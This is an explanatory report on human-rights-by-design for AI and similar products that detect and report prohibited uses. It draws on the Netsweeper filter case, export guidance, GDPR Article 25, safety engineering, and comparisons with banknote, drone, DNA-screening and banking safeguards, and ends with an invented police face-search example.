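# Human-rights-by-design for AI: products built to detect and report prohibited uses

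## What is human-rights-by-design, and where did detecting and reporting misuse come from?

Human-rights-by-design is the principle that companies should design products to respect human rights by default, and not only by policy or contract. The term gained ground in the late 2010s, when researchers and business advisers were worried about web filters, spyware and artificial intelligence. Under most early versions, companies would leave out dangerous features. Another version goes further and would have an AI product recognise a prohibited use (one that the law or the vendor's terms forbid) and alert someone who can act on it, such as the vendor, a regulator or the police.

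### The Netsweeper case

Netsweeper, a company in Waterloo, Ontario, sells a web filter to schools, businesses, governments and internet providers. The software sorts websites into categories such as "Gambling" or "Hate Speech", and the customer picks which ones to block. The company says it has sorted more than 10 billion web addresses and adds 22 million a day.

In April 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, published *Planet Netsweeper* (Dalek, Gill and colleagues, 2018), which mapped where the filter was running. The researchers searched the whole internet for the software's signature and found installations in 30 countries. They then looked closely at ten: Afghanistan, Bahrain, India, Kuwait, Pakistan, Qatar, Somalia, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. In all ten, large consumer internet providers appeared to be using it, and subscribers to such providers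 usually cannot opt out. The blocked material included religious content in Bahrain, political campaigns in the Emirates and media websites in Yemen.

Customers clearly chose some of this blocking, but some of it relied on options Netsweeper built into its product. Netsweeper supplied a category called "Alternative Lifestyles", under which the researchers found 28 sites blocked in the United Arab Emirates, including the Human Rights Campaign and, oddly, the Catholic relief organisation Caritas. In some tests, the World Health Organization's site was categorised as "Pornography", though the researchers could not tell whether Netsweeper or a local operator had put it there. The filter also had a "Countries" feature that let customers block every website from a chosen country. Dalek and colleagues could see no clear justification for it. In earlier work they had found every address ending in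 .il, Israel's domain, blocked in Yemen, but they could not confirm that this feature was responsible.

Netsweeper replied that it "cannot prevent an end-user from manually overriding its software". This is partly true, since 1,493 of the study's 2,464 blocked addresses, counted country by country, were in a "Custom" category, to which operators can add addresses themselves. India accounts for much of that total, because every address blocked there was in this category. But a customer who selects a category that the vendor has built, named and filled is using the software as supplied, not overriding it.

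Netsweeper later changed the product. Its chief technology officer said that the "Alternative Lifestyles" category had been removed as of 25 December 2018, during a campaign by LGBTQ rights groups, according to VICE's *Canadian Internet Filtering Company Says It's Stopped 'Alternative Lifestyles' Censorship*. Citizen Lab pointed out that the documentation still showed customers how to block whole countries.

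### What human rights law asks of companies

In law, human rights are claims that people hold mainly against states. The basic texts are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which binds the states that ratify it. In *Advancing Human-Rights-By-Design In The Dual-Use Technology Industry*, Penney, McKune and colleagues (2018) list the rights that filters and spyware most often affect: freedom of opinion and expression, privacy, liberty and security of the person, protection against discrimination, and the rights of minorities. Several of these rights can be limited. For example, a state may restrict expression if it does so by law, for a legitimate aim, and no more than the aim requires. Blocking a phishing site easily meets these conditions, but blocking everything published in a country would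 be very hard to defend.

Companies do not sign these treaties, but a softer standard applies to them, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011. The law firm Ropes & Gray summarises the corporate part as two responsibilities. A company should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm through its own activities, and address such harm when it occurs. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its products through its business relationships, even if it did not contribute to that harm. To meet these responsibilities, it needs a public policy commitment, a process of "due diligence" (finding, preventing and accounting for its effects on human rights) and a way to remedy harm.

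The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters for a product like Netsweeper's. Supplying the "Alternative Lifestyles" category looks like contributing. When an operator types in its own list of opposition websites, the vendor is closer to being linked to the harm through a customer, and it has to weigh how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. In both cases, the standard applies to the product as well as the contract. *Key characteristics of business respect for human rights*, a paper from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, counts better product design among the things that companies serious about the Principles will need to undertake. No court enforces the Principles as such, which is one reason so much of this history consists of guidance and recommendations.

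### From vetting the buyer to changing the product

Before design received much attention, the usual advice to sellers of sensitive technology was to examine each sale closely. *Human Rights Guidance for Cyber Security Companies* (2014), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), describes British industry guidance of this kind, which IHRB helped draft. Exporters were to examine what the product could do, where it was going, and who was buying it and why. These checks happen before the product ships, and they depend on the buyer's intentions being visible and staying the same.

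An early use of the newer term came from BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on sustainability and human rights. Its essay *Human Rights by Design* (2017) starts from the premise that companies had decades of experience in respecting human rights at mines and factories, but nothing comparable for designing products. BSR wanted human rights staff, designers and sales teams to work together on new technology, including AI. It said it had "begun exploring" the concept, and most of the essay's practical content is a list of open questions, such as what informed consent means in big data analytics. The essay does not discuss products that report their users. BSR also held a session called *Human Rights by Design* at its conference that year, with speakers from Microsoft, the internet company Oath and Human Rights Watch.

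In December 2018, the article by Penney, McKune, Lex Gill and Ronald Deibert gave the term a more precise meaning. All four had worked on the Netsweeper study. They wrote about dual-use technology, which has both legitimate and abusive applications, and wanted companies to commit to "designing tools, technologies, and services to respect human rights by default". They modeled this on privacy by design, which European data protection law already required.

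In their examples, a filter company would leave out features that enable large-scale or indiscriminate censorship, such as Netsweeper's country block. Makers of deep packet inspection equipment, which examines internet traffic as it passes through a network, would configure it so that operators could not insert spyware into the traffic or redirect people to malicious code. Communications and storage platforms would build human rights considerations into their algorithms alongside business objectives.

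These are all restrictions on what a product can do or how it behaves. In the article, people and companies do the reporting. Firms would join the Global Network Initiative, a voluntary body with self-reporting requirements and independent assessments, and governments would protect employees who blow the whistle. Penney and colleagues do not propose that the filter itself should detect and report abusive customers.

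People have since applied the term beyond surveillance equipment. In a letter, CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, supports a proposal by Canada's privacy commissioner that the law require both privacy by design and human-rights-by-design for AI.

### The 2019 proposals for detection and alerts

Detecting and reporting misuse became part of human-rights-by-design in 2019, during the debate over exports of surveillance technology. That May, David Kaye, then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, published *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), a UN report on the private surveillance industry. Its online summary, *The Special Rapporteur’s 2019 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council* (2019), lists among companies' duties to "report alleged human rights violations". Kaye had in mind systems that flag misuse, kill switches, and prompt notice to outside oversight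 bodies such as national human rights institutions. Citizen Lab and Sarah McKune, who co-wrote the 2018 article, had both sent him submissions.

The U.S. Department of State released the US government's version, the *Draft U.S. Government Guidance for the Export of Hardware, Software and Technology*, on 4 September 2019. It covered goods ranging from spyware and face recognition to drones and body-worn cameras. Alongside familiar advice about checking the buyer, it listed eight design features that would make misuse less likely. Two of them, tracking where a product is deployed and alerting the exporter to misuse, are the clearest official forerunners of an AI product that reports prohibited uses.

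The alert in the draft goes to the exporter, and no step in the department's advice passes it on to a regulator, a court or the police. The exporter is supposed to investigate complaints, disable the product remotely while it does so, offer a remedy where possible, and publish a yearly account that includes evidence of misuse. So the company that earns money from the customer also decides whether the customer has misused the product. The department also recommends collecting as little data as possible and deleting it automatically. An exporter that follows this advice strictly may have little data left for checking an alert, and the draft doesn't explain how to both limit data and check alerts.

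EFF (2019), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the draft "an excellent template" and asked for no changes. It saw the draft as building on the customer checks it had proposed in 2011. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, worried about needless restrictions on exports. It also disliked the word "surveillance" because it describes how someone uses a product more than the product itself. That is a fair point about dual-use technology, but it also supports monitoring use, because if the harm lies in how a product is used, inspecting it before sale will miss some of that harm.

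The department published the final text on 30 September 2020. The table compares the draft's features with those in Ropes & Gray's summary of the final version.

| Draft, September 2019 | Final text, September 2020 |
|---|---|
| Track deployment | Absent |
| Alert the exporter to misuse | Absent; the list has ways for individuals to report misuse |
| Strip capabilities before export | Still there |
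| Limit the use once sold | Still there, as limiting use to the authorised purpose |
| Kill switch | Absent from the list; remote disabling remains as a step after a complaint |
| Limit upgrades, updates and support | Still there, for those that add or enhance surveillance features |
| Minimise data | Still there |
| Delete data automatically | Absent |
| No equivalent | Prevent misuse of interconnected products |

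The final text kept removal and limits on use but dropped automated detection. It relies instead on people to notice abuse and complain. This spares customers from monitoring by the vendor, but it works badly for covert surveillance, because the targets often do not know about it. The department also narrowed the design advice to products going to countries that do not respect human rights and the rule of law, and qualified it with "to the extent possible and as appropriate". Its reasons for dropping the alert are unclear.

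The standing of the US State Department's guidance in late 2026 is also unclear. This matters less because the guidance never obliged exporters to build any of these features. Its text describes it as "voluntary" in the extracts reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020).

### Three design choices

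The features in the draft mix three quite different ways of dealing with abuse, and each of them puts the cost on different people.

A vendor can remove the capability that customers might misuse. If Netsweeper deleted its "Countries" feature, no customer could use it, and nobody would need to monitor what customers did. Lightspeed Systems, another filter company, removed its category for non-pornographic LGBTQ content after complaints from the American Civil Liberties Union. But removal also takes the feature away from honest customers who want it, and it doesn't fully prevent misuse. When VICE asked whether a customer could still configure the filter to block LGBTQ content without the old category, Netsweeper answered that it "cannot control how a person uses the tool".

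Alternatively, the vendor can keep the capability and block prohibited uses. For example, a filter might let a school block social media but not allow the same setting on a national network. The product then has to distinguish permitted uses from prohibited ones as they occur. AI products often do this with a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into categories. When the classifier mistakes a permitted use for a prohibited one, the product won't work for someone who is doing nothing wrong.

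The remaining choice is to detect and report misuse. The product allows the use, at least for a time, and signals that something may be wrong. This suits cases where a single action looks innocent and only the context reveals the misuse, because a person can examine the context before anyone acts on the report. But the harm may already have begun by then, and the vendor has to observe its customers to detect anything.

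Dalek and colleagues tested Netsweeper's filter by registering new websites and visiting them through internet providers that used it. In three of seven tests, on networks in Kuwait, India and Yemen, a server that the researchers believe Netsweeper controls accessed the new site within about two seconds of their visit, likely to categorise it. Such a connection tells a vendor something about what passes through its customer's network, which the vendor might use to spot censorship. It also sends information about ordinary people's browsing to a company abroad, which the researchers raised as a privacy concern.

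A vendor can combine the three choices, for instance by removing the worst capability, blocking clear abuses and reporting doubtful ones.

### From flag to response

Detecting and reporting misuse takes several steps, which different parties may carry out. First, the vendor's systems automatically raise a flag, a signal that a use may be prohibited. Someone then reviews the flag to decide whether it is correct. If it seems to be, the vendor sends an alert, a message about the suspected use, to someone who can act on it. An alert that a company chooses to send to the police or another authority is called a referral. The last step is the response, which might be a warning, a suspended account, an investigation or no action.

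Suppose that a filter flags a customer for switching on a category like "Alternative Lifestyles". The setting alone does not show whether the customer is a private household or a national internet provider, so a reviewer would need to find out. The obvious recipient for the alert may also be the wrong one. In Bahrain, the telecommunications regulator would be a natural candidate, but it had issued the public tender for a "national website filtering solution" that Netsweeper appears to have won.

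The State Department's draft had a shorter chain, in which the exporter received the alert, reviewed it and responded. The exporter was to disable the product as soon as a credible complaint arrived and keep it off until the investigation ended, so a customer who had done nothing wrong could lose the product for weeks.

People have detected and reported misuse without any automated flag. Yemen's main internet provider, YemenNet, once used a filter from Websense, whose policies ruled out government-mandated censorship. After researchers documented the censorship and published their findings, Websense cut YemenNet off. YemenNet then continued filtering with a different product, Netsweeper.

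## What do privacy by design and safety engineering teach?

Privacy by design, the model for human-rights-by-design, dates from the 1990s and has been law in the EU since 2018, so its history shows what happens when legislators make a design principle a legal duty. Safety engineering is older, and its practitioners have had to decide when a machine should physically stop people from doing something dangerous and when a warning is enough.

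### Cavoukian's seven principles

Ann Cavoukian, then Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, proposed privacy by design as a voluntary standard. These are the seven principles of Cavoukian, in *The 7 Foundational Principles*, in brief:

1. **Proactive, not reactive.** Prevent invasions of privacy instead of offering remedies afterwards.
2. **Privacy as the default setting.** Protect people who do nothing to protect themselves.
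3. **Privacy embedded into design.** Make it part of the system's architecture, not an add-on.
4. **Full functionality.** Look for designs that serve privacy and other legitimate aims together.
5. **End-to-end security.** Protect data from collection until destruction.
6. **Visibility and transparency.** Let outsiders verify that the system works as promised.
7. **Respect for user privacy.** Give people notice, access to their data and a real say over its use.

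Most of the practical content is in the second principle, in which Cavoukian asks designers to keep the collection of personal data "to a strict minimum" and to start from interactions that identify nobody.

Engineers had been working on similar ideas since the 1980s. Dewitte's *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* describes how the cryptographer David Chaum designed untraceable payments and anonymous messaging. Other researchers then argued that security should protect users from a system's owner as well as from outside attackers. That concern applies to a vendor that monitors its customers.

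### Article 25 and its enforcement

The EU made privacy by design a legal duty in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It applies to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must take measures to implement principles such as data minimisation, both when planning the processing and while carrying it out. The appropriate measures depend on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the processing and the risks to people. By default, the controller may process only the data that each specific purpose requires. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them.

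*Data protection by design and by default* (Rijo, 2026) cites an example from the European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators. An online bookshop makes customers enter a date of birth and a phone number, although it needs neither to sell a book.

A company that only makes software has no duty under Article 25. The GDPR's preamble says only that producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. This is a large gap for AI products, since the customer often decides what personal data go into them. However, a vendor that monitors customers for its own purposes would normally become a controller of the monitoring data, so Article 25 could cover the monitoring even where it doesn't cover the rest of the product. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, wants to close the gap. Its *Digital Omnibus*, a paper on the EU's current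 reform of its digital rules, proposes making manufacturers accountable for data protection by design. The reform was unfinished in late October 2026. The member states had agreed their negotiating position but the European Parliament had not, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

Regulators have used Article 25 quite often. Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023), in *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, found more than 150 decisions that mentioned it and studied 92 cases, including ten court rulings. The fines in their country-by-country list add up to about €772 million. Four Irish decisions account for €670 million of that, while the listed decisions from Austria and Denmark imposed no fines. The total overstates the effect of Article 25, because regulators often found other breaches in the same case.

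In December 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach and attributed €240 million of that to violations of Article 25. Facebook's "View As" feature let users see their own page as another person would. When used with a video uploader, it generated a digital key to that other person's account. Attackers used this flaw to access about 29 million accounts. The fine came six years after the breach, and it is small compared with the roughly €6.11 billion in total GDPR fines that CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counts.

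Regulators have enforced Article 25, but mostly after something went wrong. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that only some regulators were willing to act before any other breach of the GDPR had occurred. Fines are also a poor measure of a design rule's success, since they don't show how many companies changed a product to avoid being fined.

### Are the principles too vague to build from?

In 2011 Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz, then computer scientists in Leuven, argued that engineers could not build a system from the seven principles. Diaz presented the argument that November in the Oxford Internet Institute talk *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011). She argued that the principles "remain vague" and leave many questions open about how to apply them. Some are nearly circular. The third, for example, explains privacy by design as embedding privacy into design. A company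 could collect a great deal of data, publish a clear notice, add a consent box and plausibly claim to have followed most of the principles.

The three researchers wanted engineers to start from data minimisation, and they gave two examples. The obvious design for an electronic petition collects names and identity numbers, which leaves the state with a list of citizens' political opinions. An anonymous credential, which is a cryptographic proof of eligibility, lets the server check that a signer is a citizen and has not signed before, without revealing the signer's identity. For road tolls, a device in the car can calculate the fee and send the toll company the total with cryptographically sealed records, instead of sending details of every journey. The company catches cheats by photographing a few cars at the roadside and asking to unseal only the matching records.

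Regulators and standards bodies have since added detail. The Spanish data protection authority's *Guide to Privacy by Design* works from the seven principles to system requirements and privacy engineering. The International Organization for Standardization published 30 requirements for consumer products in 2023. The European Data Protection Board defends leaving Article 25 without a fixed list of measures, arguing that the state of the art keeps changing and that controllers should show that the measures they choose work.

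This has not satisfied the critics. Dewitte quotes the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who considers Article 25 so vague as to be "meaningless". Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, makes the milder criticism that the article communicates poorly with engineers and gives companies too little incentive to comply. Waldman's view is hard to reconcile with the fines, which suggest that regulators can recognise a bad design. But Michelakaki and Barros Vale also found that most regulators were reluctant to say which measure would have been good enough, which engineers need to know in advance.

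Better engineering methods don't solve the deeper problem of defining the right to be protected. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, complains that politicians, lawyers and engineers all skip the question of what privacy means, which he compares to promising "democracy by design" without specifying which kind of democracy. The problem is worse for human-rights-by-design, because "human rights" covers far more than privacy. The proposals that avoid this problem specify a particular feature, as Penney and colleagues did with Netsweeper's country block.

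### Collecting little and watching for misuse

Data minimisation makes misuse harder to detect. Cavoukian asks designers to minimise "identifiability, observability, and linkability" wherever possible, but a vendor looking for prohibited uses tends to need all three. It has to observe what a user does and link one action to others, because someone may split a prohibited task into steps that look innocent. It usually also has to identify the account holder, or nobody can act on the alert.

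In her fourth principle of privacy by design, Cavoukian calls privacy versus security a "false dichotomy" and says that a good design can have both. Constellation Research's *A critique of Privacy by Design* calls this idealism and the most problematic part of the framework.

Cavoukian is right in some cases. Facebook's security staff discovered the 2018 breach by noticing an unusual rise in video uploads, which can be counted without profiling each user. The road toll design also catches cheats without a full record of anyone's journeys. But in both cases the signs of abuse are easy to define and count. A government ministry that asks an AI system to sort names by political affiliation might be doing electoral research or preparing arrests. To tell which, a reviewer would probably need to read the request, and perhaps several others from the same account.

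European law doesn't forbid such monitoring outright, but it requires a specific purpose and limits what the vendor may collect and keep. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million for several violations involving location data, including keeping the data for too long. A vendor would have trouble defending the indefinite storage of all its customers' prompts in case some turn out to be evidence.

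### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers generally rank protections by how little they depend on people behaving well. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health teaches a five-level version called the hierarchy of controls. From most to least preferred, the levels are eliminating the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, installing engineering controls such as guards, changing how people work through rules and warnings, and giving them protective equipment. Machine designers use a shorter version in which they remove the hazard, guard against what is left, and warn about what the guard can't cover.

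An interlock prevents a machine from running in a dangerous state. For example, a microwave oven stops when someone opens the door. US regulations require at least two interlocks on every microwave oven, plus a monitor that disables the oven if a required interlock fails.

The maker of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, replaced the hardware interlocks of an earlier model with software checks. Without them, the machine gave six massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal, according to Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation. The earlier model had a similar software fault, but its hardware blew a fuse and the patient was safe. In one accident in Texas, the Therac-25 displayed "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to frequent error messages, pressed the key to proceed. Alerts about misuse carry the same risk, because people who see them often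 may learn to ignore them.

Event recorders help people find out what happened, though they don't stop it from happening. The recorder in a car continually overwrites a short stretch of data, such as speed and braking, and saves it only in a crash. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule extending the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20. Under a 2015 US law the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to read them. Recording can also change behaviour. Peter Wouters and John Bos reported in 2000 that recorders cut accidents by roughly 20% in a trial with vehicle fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands. The drivers knew about the recorders, so the trial is evidence for open monitoring, not covert monitoring.

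Detecting and reporting misuse belongs in the lower part of safety engineering's hierarchy of controls, with rules and warnings, because an alert has no effect until somebody reads it and acts. A classifier that blocks a prohibited use is closer to an interlock, though it is far less reliable than the switch that turns off a microwave oven when the door opens.

The ranking doesn't transfer perfectly, because a customer who wants to censor a country, unlike a saw blade, may well search for gaps in the safeguards. Reporting also has one advantage over a guard, since it can identify someone who would otherwise try again with another product.

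### Four systems that recognise forbidden uses

For decades, companies have been building products that recognise forbidden uses. The table compares four such systems and lists drones twice because the largest drone manufacturer changed its approach.

| System | Trigger | Response | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote detection | Pattern or watermark in an image | Refuses to copy or open it | The user |
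| DJI drones in the US, before 2025 | Position inside a restricted zone | Refuses to fly there without an unlock | The user, and DJI if the user requests an unlock |
| DJI drones in the US, since January 2025 | Position inside a mapped zone | Warns the pilot | The user; a separate radio signal identifies the drone to anyone nearby |
| DNA synthesis screening | Order resembles a dangerous sequence, or the customer looks doubtful | Holds the order for review and may refuse it | The provider, and in serious cases the FBI |
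| Suspicious-activity reports | Transactions that look criminal | Reports, usually without blocking | The US Treasury, but not the customer |

**Banknotes.** Central banks have the unusual advantage of printing the object they want machines to recognise. Euro notes and many others carry a pattern of five small circles, which Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified in 2002 after a colour copier would not copy euro notes. Image software checks for a different signal, a digital watermark, with a module supplied by a consortium of central banks. In January 2004 the Associated Press reported that Adobe had quietly added this module to Photoshop at the banks' request. The consortium says the technology cannot track what people do with their computers.

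No error rate seems to have been published, but the design itself causes some false positives. US law allows one-sided colour pictures of dollar notes if they are clearly larger or smaller than real notes. The software can refuse the image before the user has chosen a size.

The blocks' effect on counterfeiting is hard to judge. In 1995, less than 1% of the counterfeit money recovered in the US came from digital printing. By fiscal year 2013 the share was nearly 60%, according to Secret Service figures reported by Bloomberg. Printers had become cheaper and better by then, and the share might have been even higher without the blocks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank counted 554,000 counterfeits in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes. Holograms and special paper are probably a major reason that rate is low.

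Many colour laser printers also contain something more like an event recorder. In 2005 EFF decoded a grid of barely visible yellow dots from a Xerox printer, which gave the machine's serial number and the time of printing. The printer adds these dots to ordinary pages too, so they could identify the source of a political leaflet as easily as the source of a forged banknote.

**Drones.** For more than a decade, DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, used geofencing, which compares a drone's satellite position with a map of restricted zones. Around major airports and other sensitive sites, the drone would not take off or would stop at the boundary. Pilots with permission had to ask DJI to unlock the zone, which could delay rescue teams and other legitimate operators.

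On 13 January 2025 DJI announced that it was replacing these blocks in the US with warnings that the pilot can dismiss. It argued that responsibility belonged with the pilot, that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require geofencing, and that the authorities now had better tools. Four days earlier, a DJI drone had hit a firefighting plane over Los Angeles, making a hole in its wing and grounding it for several days. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and said there was substantial evidence that geofencing had improved aviation safety.

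The best of those tools is Remote ID, a radio signal with which a drone broadcasts its identity, its location and the position of its controller. The FAA has enforced the requirement since March 2024. The US thus moved from blocking towards a kind of reporting, but the recipients weren't ready. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that state and local police knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but many are unconfirmed, so these reports are a weak basis for comparing the two approaches.

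Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Software compares the order with a database, and a specialist reviews any close match, because vaccine researchers have legitimate uses for such sequences. The company also checks who the customer is. US government guidance advises companies to contact the FBI when they cannot resolve a serious concern. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen orders, and they estimate that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

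Two tests suggest that the comparison software is better than the system around it. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their partners used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Some screening tools initially missed many of them, but after updates the tools caught on average 97% of the versions most likely to work. But when researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, tested the providers themselves by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, 36 of 38 providers shipped them.

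Screening is also largely voluntary in the US, so a customer refused by one company can try a less careful one. In 2024 the White House set out to make federally funded scientists buy only from providers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 required that framework to be revised.

US law requires banks to file suspicious-activity reports on transactions of $5,000 or more that they suspect involve crime. Software flags unusual patterns, staff investigate, and the bank generally has 30 days to file a report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. The law prohibits the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects it from civil lawsuits over the report.

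FinCEN received 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The best public figures on errors come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, which surveyed 19 of them about their activity in 2017. Their systems raised about 16 million flags, which led to some 640,000 reports, or 4% of the flags. Among banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held for all 19 banks, law enforcement followed up on about one flag in 600.

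The survey's sponsors want lighter rules. The follow-up rate also understates the reports' value, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. IRS criminal investigators say that about 87% of the investigations they opened from 2022 to 2024 had a main subject who appeared in Bank Secrecy Act filings. But those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions, so the figure doesn't show how useful the suspicious activity reports are on their own.

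The people exposed have little recourse. A bank may close the account of a customer it has reported, and the customer cannot contest the report because the bank must keep it secret.

### Why some worked better than others

None of the four has strong public evidence that it reduced the harm it targets, so any ranking is partly guesswork. Some of their differences help explain their problems.

A narrow target makes recognition easier. The banknote software in copiers looks for a mark that was put there deliberately, and a geofence needs only coordinates and an accurate map. Scanning for known child abuse images is similarly narrow, because the software compares files with an existing list. DNA screening also starts with a list, but it then requires a judgement about the customer. Banks have the broadest target, "suspicious" activity, and they discard about 24 of every 25 flags. Most prohibited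 uses of AI are closer to the bank's problem than to the copier's, because a request to track a journalist, for example, carries no identifying mark.

Reports also need a recipient who can use them. FinCEN gives banks one place to send reports, a standard form and a database that investigators search. Remote ID broadcasts drone information to anyone within radio range, including police officers who may not know the system exists. A copier that blocks the copying of banknotes needs no recipient because it sends no report. That protects the user's privacy, but no one learns about a forger who keeps trying.

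A legal duty helps keep a safeguard in place when it becomes inconvenient. DJI could drop its drones' flight blocks because no US rule required them, and DNA providers that screen orders carefully compete with others that don't. By contrast, a bank that stops monitoring transactions risks severe penalties. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for six years.

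But the economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that if banks are fined for missing a crime but not for filing a needless report, they will report too much, making the useful reports harder to find. An AI vendor under a similar duty would have the same incentive to over-report its customers' private conversations.

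## How does a company turn a list of prohibited uses into product requirements?

A vendor's list of prohibited uses mostly consists of short legal sentences, such as "do not use this product to suppress lawful protest". An engineer can't test software against a sentence like that, so someone has to decide what signs of protest suppression the product could detect, what the software should do about them, and how to check that it works.

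### From a right to a requirement

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) offers a three-level method for turning values into product requirements. The top level is a value that human rights protect, such as privacy. The middle level consists of norms, the properties a product needs to support that value in a particular setting. The bottom level consists of requirements that engineers or managers can carry out. In the paper's example, privacy leads to three norms: informed consent, confidentiality and the ability to erase one's data. Consent then becomes a requirement for an opt-in, and confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

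Designers cannot deduce the lower levels from the upper ones. For example, informed consent is a sensible way to interpret privacy in a shopping app, but it is useless for a database of crime suspects. Designers therefore have to give a reason for each link, such as that a requirement is a means to the norm above it or removes an obstacle to it. People can then debate each link separately. They can also spot norms that have no requirement beneath them, which means nothing in the product implements them.

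A rule in the vendor's terms usually belongs in the middle level. The company has to work upwards to identify the right that the rule protects, and downwards to determine what to build.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven want the company to consult people throughout the design process, including those who don't use the product but are affected by it. Designers identify the people and values at stake, ask those people what they need, build something, and then consult them again. They can use interviews, surveys and "value scenarios", which are imagined stories about the product that include malicious uses. Designers should hold off on the obvious technical fix until they have heard from people who are often overlooked. They should also treat a group's silence as a warning, since the group may have given up on the process.

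The two researchers treat human rights as moral values rather than case law, so the resulting requirements can go further than the law does. This matters for a vendor whose customer may legally do something the vendor's terms forbid.

They leave some awkward questions open, including who picks the people to consult, how to measure agreement, and when to stop. They also ask whether an outside body should certify the process. Without one, a company that wants an easy answer can consult only people likely to give it.

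### What an impact assessment adds

A human rights impact assessment is a structured review of whom a product could harm, how badly, and how likely that harm is. It is a good source of requirements because it makes a team think about uses they never intended.

Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, proposed such a review to the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation. Their questionnaire includes two questions about prohibited systems, meaning those on the EU's list of banned AI. The first is whether the planned system is on the list, and a team that answers yes should stop. The second is whether someone could repurpose or use the system in a way that falls under the list. A yes to this question counts as a major risk factor. The team must then add mechanisms that limit the system to its original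 purpose and provide evidence of them in an "assurance case", a structured argument that outsiders can examine. A team that answers "unsure" must find out before going further.

A vendor can easily apply the repurposing question to its own list of prohibited uses. For each item, the team asks whether a customer could use the product that way. If so, the team needs a requirement that addresses that use and proof that the requirement works.

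The version that the Council of Europe adopted, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), is softer. It is voluntary guidance, and its risk lists don't set even minimum standards. It keeps a question about repurposing, with the example of someone turning a face recognition system for checking identity into a live search for petty criminals at a concert. It advises updating or repeating the assessment in such cases, but doesn't call for proof that limits exist. A neighbouring question does mention built-in limits on scope, traceability, human review and clear responsibility for oversight.

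The Council prefers avoiding harm to mitigating it, as safety engineers do in their hierarchy of controls. Its next preferences are to restore the people affected to their earlier situation and to compensate them. An alert about misuse can at best mitigate harm.

### An invented example: face search for city police

Suppose a company sells face-search software to the police of a city with 600,000 residents. The product, the city and the thresholds below are invented, but the technology works roughly as *Eyes on the Watchers*, by Cronin, Saavedra Rionda and colleagues, describes it. An officer uploads a "probe image" of an unknown person. The software finds the face, converts it into a form that a computer can compare, searches a reference database of known people, and returns possible matches with probability scores.

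The company's terms forbid using the product against lawful protest, and the right at stake is peaceful assembly. People who expect the police to identify them at a march may stay home, even if nobody is arrested.

Leslie and colleagues' scoring system gives a rough idea of how seriously to take the risk of misuse. It adds scores for gravity (1 to 4), the number of people affected (0.5 to 2) and likelihood (1 to 4). If the team rates the harm as critical (3), counts the whole city as affected (1.5) and considers misuse possible (2), the total is 6.5, which is "high". If misuse is very likely (4), the total rises to 8.5, or "very high", and the team should consult experts and the public on whether the risk is acceptable. The bands are crude. In their text, Leslie and colleagues rate a serious and likely harm to up to 10,000 people as high risk, but their formula gives 5.5, which is moderate.

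The next step is to write the norm, such as "The police do not use the product to identify people because they took part in a lawful protest." A ban on all face searches at protests would be simpler, but it would also prevent a search for someone who stabbed a bystander during a march. The narrower norm depends on the reason for a search, which software can't observe, so the requirements have to rely on outward signs of that reason.

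The company writes three requirements. The first is that the software won't run a search until the officer enters a case number that matches an open case in the police records system. The software then logs the case number, the officer, the time, the source of the image and the database searched, and officers can't edit the log.

The company also wants the software to flag bulk searches of crowd footage, meaning police searches for more than ten different faces from the same place and day. The software counts faces across all officers, because otherwise six officers could each search for ten faces without raising a flag. This works only if the officer enters the source of the footage truthfully, or if the file still contains its time and location.

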